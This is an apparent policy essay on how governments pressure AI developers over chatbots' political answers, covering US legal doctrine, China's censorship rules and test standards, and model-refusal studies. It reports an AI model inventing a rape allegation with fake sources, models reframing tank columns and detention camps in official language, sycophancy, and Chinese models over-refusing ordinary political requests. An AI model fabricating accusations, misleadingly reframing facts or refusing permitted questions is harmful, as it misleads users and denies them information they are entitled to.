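Members of Congress complained about chatbots before Bailey did. In June 2024 three Republican senators, including JD Vance, now the vice president, asked Google how it had developed Gemini and what it was doing to prevent political bias. *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2024) accuses the model of disregarding historical facts "to align with woke ideology." But users' mockery of Gemini's historically inaccurate images had already led Google to stop it from generating pictures of people that February, more than three months before the senators wrote.

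In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, sought records from 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, to find out whether Biden officials had pressed them to censor AI. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reports that he asked for five years of communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination." Engadget calls the requests subpoenas, while the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes letters. The difference matters because a company can decline a letter but risks a contempt charge if it defies a subpoena.

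Jordan was investigating jawboning and didn't ask anyone to change a chatbot's answers, but his inquiry could still have influenced those answers. A company that expects to hand over its correspondence about bias may do less work on bias, or put less of it in writing. His committee has also demanded records of technology companies' dealings with foreign governments, and in March 2026 he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that existing subpoenas covered their contacts with European officials. By then technology companies had given the committee thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

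Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025), a Tennessee Republican, told Google on October 30, 2025, that its Gemma model had invented a rape allegation against her and provided links to news articles that did not exist. Gemma had also falsely linked the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child rape. She told Google to "shut it down until you can control it" and gave the company a week to explain what had gone wrong and what it was doing about ideological bias in its models.

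Google soon removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, as Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reported. In a second letter, dated November 19, Blackburn objected that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that developers could still use it. Google had replied that such fabrications were unavoidable in language models, but she countered that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question.

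Her letter probably contributed to the withdrawal, given the timing. But Starbuck was already suing Google, and any company would want to stop its product from generating a false rape accusation against a senator. Google also made the model harder to reach without changing its output. Blackburn described the errors as part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures," but two false accusations aren't enough to establish a pattern. A researcher would have to ask the model the same question about many politicians from both parties.

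### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that would apply a theory similar to Bailey's across the industry. President Trump had ordered the commission in December 2025 to issue such a statement. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the commission would use its power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" against companies that secretly steer their systems away from what users request or reasonably expect. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited the public to tell the FTC about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends."

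A company could avoid trouble by making clear that it was putting other objectives ahead of those users expect, according to a summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith interprets this as requiring repeated, clear and conspicuous disclosure, so a long specification on a company's website might not be enough. The commission also warned that steering could be deceptive even if a company did it to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act.

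The draft's examples are politically one-sided. In a joint comment, the digital rights advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) quote the draft's warnings about developers who train models to correct "historical injustices" or to pursue "so-called 'equity.'"

The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. It doesn't create a new offense, but companies learn from it how an agency that can already investigate them interprets the law. The three groups argue that the draft's vagueness invites jawboning. Their concern is reasonable, because a developer can't easily predict which answer a user would "reasonably expect" about, say, the causes of poverty.

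Governments also investigate chatbots over matters other than politics. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the states asked about advertising, personal data, the treatment of minors and ChatGPT's *sycophancy*, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon) reports that the company promised to respond "constructively." If OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic, the assistant might agree less readily with users' political opinions, but neither major party would gain an obvious advantage.

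### The September 2026 accord

The most prominent agreement between the White House and AI companies does not seem to address how AI assistants answer political questions. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee supervise the process.

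Mascellino reports no term about political slant, and neither does Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The monitoring is also supposed to cover "alignment," which usually means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. An official could try to interpret that word to include ideology, but there is no sign that anyone has.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding." It mentions that laws or regulations might follow, which gives companies some reason to keep officials happy. Companies have the same reason in almost any dealings with a government that could regulate them, and it isn't evidence that anyone asked them to change their assistants' answers.

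### When does persuasion become coercion?

Officials may argue with companies. In Senate testimony, a scholar at the Hoover Institution (2025) quoted a definition of jawboning that covers persuasion as well as pressure. Lakier gives the example of officials who appeal to a news organization's sense of civic responsibility when asking it to withhold information that could harm national security. The First Amendment allows such requests but forbids coercion.

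The Supreme Court addressed the difference in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and four publishers sued.

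The commission argued that it was only giving advice, since it could not ban a book or prosecute anybody. The court ruled against it, writing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats." An agency can therefore violate the First Amendment without any power to enforce its wishes, as Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) points out.

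Maria Vullo, the official in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), had regulatory power over insurance companies in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA) said she had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. She was free to criticize the NRA, but she couldn't use her authority over insurers to punish its speech.

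The court endorsed four factors that lower courts had used to recognize a threat: the official's words and tone, whether the official had regulatory authority, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

Most of the factors in this test count against Bailey's letters. He had the authority to investigate, cited the law he might use and announced, "We will not allow AI to become just another tool for manipulation." The companies have not said how they perceived the letters, but no single factor decides a case. Bailey could reply that he was enforcing an ordinary law against false advertising. That defense is reasonable when an assistant gets facts wrong, but much weaker when it gives an opinion about presidents.

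Blackburn is in a stronger legal position. A single senator can't prosecute or fine a company, although her seat on the committee that questioned Google gave her some influence. More importantly, the Constitution protects false accusations of crime much less than it protects political opinions. Her broader demand about ideological bias would be harder to defend if she could enforce it.

Winning such a case may not bring compensation. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Officials who make similar threats today will find that defense harder to use because the Supreme Court has now ruled.

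### Who can sue?

The developer can sue most easily because it receives the threat and knows what it changed, but it may not want to. Douek told Platformer that the formal rule "doesn't matter" if a company's political incentives are to appease officials.

Users have a much harder time challenging government pressure in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court required the plaintiffs to show that particular officials' pressure on particular platforms would probably harm them in the future. The platforms had begun moderating posts about COVID-19 before much of the pressure, and they had their own reasons to continue. Developers likewise have commercial reasons to avoid political controversy, so a user who noticed that an assistant had started avoiding questions about the president would struggle to show that an official caused the change.

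The plaintiffs in *Murthy* also claimed a right to hear what other people would have posted. The court rejected this as too broad, because it would let almost any social media user sue over anybody's censored post. A listener needs a specific connection to the speaker. Someone who regularly asks ChatGPT about politics might meet that requirement more easily, since the answer is addressed to them, but they would still have to prove that an official had changed the answer.

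Someone else harmed by the pressure might have a better case. The publishers in *Bantam Books* and the NRA in *Vullo* could sue over threats that officials made to other businesses, because they could identify the threats and the resulting harm to themselves. A newspaper might be in a similar position if an assistant stopped citing its reporting after an official complained, but it would first have to learn about the complaint.

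### Is an assistant's answer protected speech?

These precedents apply only if an assistant's answers, or the choices behind them, count as speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether they do. The closest case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that it is not the government's job to "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression."

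An assistant writes its own text, which might seem to make the argument easier. Public Knowledge and its partners point out that courts have protected software code, search results and video games whose content varies with the player's actions. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also defends AI output as protected speech. Both groups stress that people have their own right to receive information, so a court could protect users without deciding that a machine has rights.

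*Moody* leaves room for doubt, however. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid, and did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves moderation to an AI tool that decides for itself what is hateful. A developer that instructs its model not to take sides on abortion has clearly made such a choice, but it is less obvious that anyone is expressing anything if a slant emerges from training by accident.

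One federal trial court has been skeptical that chatbot output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In 2025 the judge refused, saying she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, although the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

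Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that chatbots deserve "far weaker" protection than social media because they are services responding to individual users. He wrote the paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and mainly wants to justify age checks, parental oversight and transparency rules. None of these measures requires officials to judge a political opinion, so a court could uphold them all and still reject a rule about how to rank presidents.

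FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* warns that if courts deny AI speech any protection, "nothing would stop" officials from mandating outputs. This is somewhat overstated, because officials still couldn't punish a company for its executives' own political statements, and users could still claim a right to information. Even weak protection would bar some kinds of rules. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that even when a government may ban a category of speech, such as fighting words, it can't ban only the examples whose message it dislikes.

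### What conditions can the government attach to its money?

The government has more freedom when it spends than when it regulates, but it can't attach an *unconstitutional condition* to its funding, a requirement that the recipient give up a right the government couldn't take away directly. Three Supreme Court cases about public funding help define this limit.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The government could fund some kinds of advice and not others. The rules applied only to the funded project, so a clinic could still advocate abortion through a separately funded program.

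*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) concerned a vaguer condition. Congress had told the federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when awarding grants. The court upheld the law because officials only had to take those standards into account. It tolerated more vagueness than it would in a criminal law, but warned that officials could not use grants to penalize disfavored viewpoints.

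In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition on federal money for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. Recipients had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which some groups feared would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The condition required recipients to profess the government's belief as their own, including in work they paid for themselves. The Court held that the government could define the program it funded but couldn't use the money to control speech outside that program.

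All three cases involved grants or subsidies. A government buyer arguably has a stronger claim, since it will use the product itself. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for criticizing officials, subject to the government's legitimate interests as a customer. The case was brought by a Kansas trash hauler who said that a county had ended his contract because he criticized its officials.

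### One term applied to two products

Suppose a benefits agency buys an assistant from a developer that sells the same model to the public. The contract requires the assistant to explain the main positions on contested political questions without endorsing any of them.

If the term covers only the agency's copy, it is very likely valid. The agency decides how to answer people who use its own website, and the developer can still tell everyone else whatever it likes. This arrangement closely resembles *Rust*. Even Public Knowledge and its partners, who strongly oppose the FTC's proposal, accept that the July 2025 order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

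Suppose the term covers every model the company sells. A student at home who asked about abortion would get an answer dictated by a federal contract, though the agency didn't pay for the conversation and has no use for it. *Alliance for Open Society* points strongly toward striking down this version, and it wouldn't matter much that the term is even-handed. The agency couldn't save the term by arguing that the developer was free to refuse the contract, since the AIDS groups in that case had been free to refuse the money.

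The difficult cases combine features of both. A term might formally cover only the agency's copy of the model but require training changes when the developer can't afford to train a separate model. The clinics in *Rust* had to keep their federally funded work physically and financially separate, and the court accepted that burden. A large developer that could tune a separate model would therefore probably lose. A small one might argue that the term controls its consumer product in practice, but these cases give courts no guidance on how to treat a shared model.

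A contract term that requires one-sided answers from the agency's own copy of an assistant is also hard to judge. If a trade agency's public chatbot had to praise tariffs, the government could argue that it was only choosing its own message, as it does in a leaflet. The Constitution might allow this, though Congress often bars agencies from spending money on unauthorized propaganda. The requirement would look worse if people thought the praise was the developer's independent assessment.

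Finally, an agency might leave politics out of the contract but drop the developer because its consumer chatbot criticized the president. *Umbehr* would be the most useful precedent if the chatbot's answers count as the company's speech. The developer would also have to prove the agency's motive, the issue on which Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit.

### Who should decide what is neutral?

The legal limits don't settle whether governments should influence these answers at all. Officials who press for neutrality often say they are correcting an abuse of private power. Voters can't remove the executives of AI companies, and users usually can't tell whether an answer reflects the evidence or a developer's preferences. Ferguson's proposal would at least make companies admit their aims, which is attractive even to someone who dislikes his examples.

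Public Knowledge and its partners oppose the proposal but accept part of this account. They argue that no stage of building a useful assistant is purely factual, because developers must choose what it learns and which answers to reward. They quote the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who observe that even a representative group of human raters would probably reproduce the biases of its society. This supports the complaint that companies have real influence over the answers, but it also means that a regulator has no neutral model to restore.

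An official who orders neutrality must therefore choose a version of it. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a future commission could use the same power to declare that a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety deceives consumers. They compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must change their editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer. The comparison is imperfect because many readers know a newspaper's politics, while a company may sell its assistant as impartial. But if a company advertises balance and secretly instructs its model to favor one party, existing law can deal with that without making anyone the judge of accuracy in general.

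A requirement to give the correct date of an election doesn't favor anyone's opinion, so the groups go too far in suggesting that even a perfectly neutral accuracy standard would discriminate by viewpoint. Their objection is much stronger for questions such as Bailey's, where officials would have to decide which opinion is accurate.

The government's case is strongest when it acts as an ordinary buyer, but that justification doesn't cover Bailey's letters or the FTC's proposal, which concern products other people use. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is slanted can try Grok or Claude, though switching helps less if most assistants share the same slant. For that problem, Public Knowledge and its partners recommend enforcing competition law.

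## What do other governments make assistants say or leave out?

American officials who dislike a chatbot's answers have to use contracts, letters and investigations, because the Constitution limits what they can order. China's government can directly order companies to change the answers. It has rules about what an assistant may say, a registration system for the companies that offer one, and a technical standard with pass marks. Other governments have made narrower demands, mostly of companies based abroad.

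### China's rules for generative AI

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values," an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law.

The Measures also list content that a service may not generate. Many countries restrict some of it, such as the promotion of terrorism. Other bans protect the state, such as those on content that undermines "social stability" or harms "the nation's image." The list makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of soldiers killing protesters could still be illegal.

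A provider is legally responsible for what its model writes. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the output, fix the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it to regulators. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and what rules the company gave its human labelers. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

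An early draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before serving the public. The final text limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). A general-purpose chatbot almost certainly qualifies, since anyone can ask it about politics. Providers of these services must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

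Registration has become routine in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* (2026) lists 1,245 services that had completed filing by October 31, 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. Another 955 apps that run on already filed models had registered with local offices. Each app must display its model's name and filing number.

Foreign companies can't avoid these rules by serving Chinese users from abroad. The Measures let the regulator arrange "technical measures" against a foreign service that doesn't comply. China had begun blocking ChatGPT months before the Measures took effect.

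The Chinese government has since extended the same political terms to new products. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes rules for human-like chatbots that took effect on July 15, 2026. They prohibit "historical nihilism," the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. That month the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft revision of its general internet rules that would require online services to uphold the Party's leadership as well as the core socialist values.

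### The exam for a Chinese model

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, turns the Measures into tests that a company can run. It lists 31 kinds of risk in a model's output. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, and most of the rest involve commercial wrongdoing or harm to individuals.

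| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list for finding risky content | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None |
| General test questions | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500, updated monthly | At most 5 percent refused |

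Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the general set and at least 300 from each of the refusal sets. The standard also requires companies to check a sample from each source before collecting pre-training text from it. They can't use a source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy."

The standard requires at least 2,000 test questions and 500 questions that a model must refuse, far fewer than the press often reports. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report, published before the standard, that regulators require 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Regulators may still ask for more than the standard does, and a cautious company may prepare more.

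The questions a model must not refuse are just as important politically, because they have to cover China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs," among other subjects. A company can't pass by making its model refuse anything related to Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the political system without harming the nation's image, and the safest way to do both is to repeat the official account. The scoring gives companies an incentive to do this even if no official asks for a particular answer.

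The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports the registration process, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

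There is some direct evidence that enforcement changes products. From April to July 2025, China's internet regulator ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. According to its report, quoted in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and companies including 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator had an obvious interest in announcing success, but for most American cases researchers don't have even an official account that ties a government campaign to changes at named companies.

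### How Chinese models answer

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, who wrote that study, asked each of four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating every question 100 times. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even with refusals excluded.

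DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law." But BaiChuan and ChatGLM had error rates of about 8 percent, within the American range, so inaccuracy distinguishes Chinese models from American ones less clearly than refusal does.

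Pan and Xu also considered explanations other than regulation. The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese training text is not the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive political topics, where it should have persisted if the cause were weaker technology or different customers.

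ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 Measures, and it refused far less than the others. This is consistent with the Measures causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which might explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the censorship. Three of the four Chinese models they tested date from 2023.

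More recent tests suggest that some Chinese models still refuse many requests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with harmless political requests and with requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests but only 18 percent of the critical ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a compliance rate 64 percentage points lower for the critical requests. Part of that gap came from Moonshot's own filter, which is separate from the model and blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests than with the harmless ones.

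Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether refusals follow the Chinese state's concerns. They gave models the same political request set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. General caution about politics can't easily explain this, since the requests were otherwise identical.

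Liu and colleagues also compared requests to express an opinion with requests to organize people. Earlier research found that Chinese censors often tolerate harsh criticism of the government but suppress posts that could help citizens act together. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern and were reluctant to help organize even peaceful demonstrations in support of the government, but they also refused some ordinary criticism. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies refuse too much because the state may punish them for allowing forbidden content, while it has less reason to punish an unnecessary refusal. The standard's 5 percent limit should discourage some of this, though only on the questions a company chooses to include.

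### From refusal to reframing

A model can also comply with censorship rules by reframing a subject instead of refusing to discuss it. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese models and two from elsewhere, all of which can interpret pictures as well as text. They used 200 images of subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 1989 democracy protests, and in some tests they named the subject without showing a picture. They asked questions in both Chinese and English and collected 21,708 responses.

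An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, then marked whether each response refused and, separately, whether it advanced the government's official account. Two of the responses, for example, contained no refusal but made their subject sound harmless. One described a column of tanks in central Beijing as a "military parade" that conveyed "grandeur and national pride," and the other called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center."

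The researchers compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, released between August 2024 and November 2025. The share of responses with official framing rose from 4.8 percent to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33 percent. Refusals fell from 9 percent to 5.4 and then 2, before rising to 4.6 in the newest model. Someone who counted only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming more open.

The later models also wrote about four times as much, which may explain part of the increase, since longer answers have more room for an official phrase. The models differed in size, and the newest had a different design. Yang and colleagues call the trend descriptive because four generations are too few for a reliable statistical test. The trend also covers only one company's smaller models, and the continued refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi suggest that not every Chinese developer's models have changed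 in the same way.

Framing is harder to measure than refusal. Three human experts agreed almost perfectly about which responses were refusals but much less about which ones advanced the official account. When the AI judge flagged official framing, most of the experts usually agreed, but the judge missed more than half of the cases they identified. The true rates of official framing are therefore probably higher than the reported ones.

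Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the rate of official framing, and non-Chinese models showed this effect too. Training text that the Chinese state has influenced could contribute to the effect even if the government gave the developer no order. Chinese models used official framing more often than the others overall, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which AI judge marked the answers.

Users who get a refusal at least know that they have reached a limit. They can rephrase the question, try another assistant or wonder why the subject is sensitive. A fluent, false answer gives them no reason to do any of this, and they would notice the problem only if they already knew the facts. Pan and Xu point out that people who know a subject well often ask about it just to test the system, while people who ask in order to learn are the most likely to be misled.

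Automated checks also miss reframed answers more often than refusals. Yang and colleagues found that a program searching for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of refusals but less than 5 percent of reframed answers. To find reframing, a regulator or journalist has to compare each answer with an independent account of what happened.

### Pressure on assistants built abroad

Governments of countries without a leading AI company can still threaten to restrict a foreign company's product. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and it replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law.

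On March 1 Chandrasekhar's ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. It also told them not to permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. After the technology industry complained, Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not startups. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the need for permission and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

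Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem with the Modi answer, which is good evidence that the complaint had an effect. That month it also stopped Gemini from answering many questions about India's coming election. The complaint is a weaker explanation for that change, because Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would set similar limits for the American election.

In July 2025, Grok insulted Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, in replies on the social network X. A court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's content, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey that can lead to prison.

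The order restricted what people in Turkey could see, but it doesn't show that Turkey changed the model. xAI did delete posts and withdraw the instruction to be "politically incorrect" that same week, but Grok's praise of Hitler was causing outrage in many countries, which gave the company ample reason to act without a Turkish court order.

In 2026 Brazil adopted a rule that applies to every candidate. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reported that its electoral court approved a set of AI rules on March 2, ahead of the October vote. According to Courthouse News, chatbots may not recommend a vote, favor a candidate or prioritize information about particular contenders. The ban on recommendations and rankings applies even when a user asks for them.

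Companies did not comply immediately in Brazil. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that in April chatbots were still answering questions about who was the best candidate. A legal command therefore does not prove that a product has changed. The companies may have needed more time, or they may have had difficulty making a model refuse such questions reliably.

The United Arab Emirates has sought influence through a business partnership. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI company, on a version of ChatGPT that would use the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's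 national security adviser.

OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's own use. The company planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE and to adapt it only where local law prohibits certain content. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that the global version would notify users when content broke local rules. Users of a model fine-tuned to follow a political line might get no such notice that something was missing.

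The evidence on the UAE's political aims comes from one unnamed person and concerns a product still in development, so it can't show how the finished assistant will answer. But the plan supports Rozenshtein's argument that a company can satisfy a government with a separate version. OpenAI chose fine-tuning over retraining because it was cheaper.

### National models with a political purpose

A government that distrusts foreign assistants can support one of its own. It may only want a model that handles the national language well, so the motive isn't necessarily political. Amrani (2026), commenting on the Semafor report, wondered why the UAE wasn't relying on the models it had already developed, even if they were less advanced. A government may have to choose between the assistant it controls most and the one people want to use.

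In May 2024, China's internet regulator announced plans for a chatbot that would follow political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy. Ball and Hackemann also point to reports of state intervention, or of attempts to build models that follow the government's agenda, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. They mention these countries only briefly and don't compare the models' answers.

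Tests that include Russian models offer some indirect evidence. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They looked for refusals and for answers that left out or played down important facts. They found both in models from every region, but mostly in forms tailored to the developer's home audience. A company might tailor answers this way because of the law, its customers or its own politics, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a state designed the model's answers.

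### Illegal content or unwelcome opinion?

Democracies also require companies to block some content. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, and Germany bans Holocaust denial. Applying such laws to a chatbot doesn't make a government a censor in the sense people usually mean when they criticize China. Viewpoint rules are different because they allow or forbid a statement according to whose side it takes.

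One way to tell such rules apart is to change the subject of the statement and see whether the rule still applies. Liu and colleagues used a similar method when they made the same request about China and about another country. A ban on inciting violence should still apply when the target changes, but China's ban on harming "the nation's image" protects only China.

Turkey's insult law doesn't pass this test easily, because it gives the president protection that ordinary citizens don't have. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a conviction under that law violated freedom of expression. A defender of the order against Grok could argue that some of its answers were vulgar abuse that added nothing to political debate. That might justify removing those answers, but not a law that makes insulting the president a special offense.

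Brazil's rule passes because it protects all candidates equally, but it could still keep useful information from voters. An assistant that compared candidates' records on deforestation might seem to be ranking the candidates, so a cautious company might keep its assistant from discussing them at all. The court's concern is reasonable, though, because a popular assistant that favored one candidate could reach millions of voters privately.

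Even democracies disagree about which speech the law may restrict. Many Europeans regard Holocaust denial as a malicious falsehood that the law can punish, while American courts would probably treat a general ban as unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies differ over hate speech, but propose international human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, as a minimum standard. Most disputes would remain, since governments also disagree about what those rights require.

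A rule's wording may not show whether officials enforce it neutrally. The requirement to prevent bias in India's advisory named no party or opinion, but the ministry issued the advisory a week after a chatbot gave an unflattering answer about India's prime minister. To judge whether enforcement was neutral, one would need to know if officials also objected when a chatbot was equally harsh about the opposition.

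## How does a government's influence get into a model?

Government pressure can affect an assistant's answers only by changing the text the model learns from, its later training, its instructions or the software around it. Most of these changes need the developer's cooperation, but a government can influence the training text without contacting the developer.

### Pre-training: state news in the training text

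Each time a model predicts the next piece of a document, pre-training adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct prediction more likely. A phrase that appears on thousands of websites therefore has more influence than one that appears once. Governments that script the news create this repetition because many newspapers print the same wording. These governments' outlets also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some have sued to keep their articles out of training data.

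Waight and colleagues looked for Chinese state news in CulturaX, a public collection of training data. They compared its documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political philosophy. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Overall, 1.64 percent of documents matched, but the rate was between 3 and 24 percent for documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

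The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state news, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is probably the fairer comparison.

Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so the team tested the models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of state news, gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. Models including GPT-4o and Claude Opus completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. The models did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The developers had probably trained them on state news, knowingly or not.

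### What more state news does to a model

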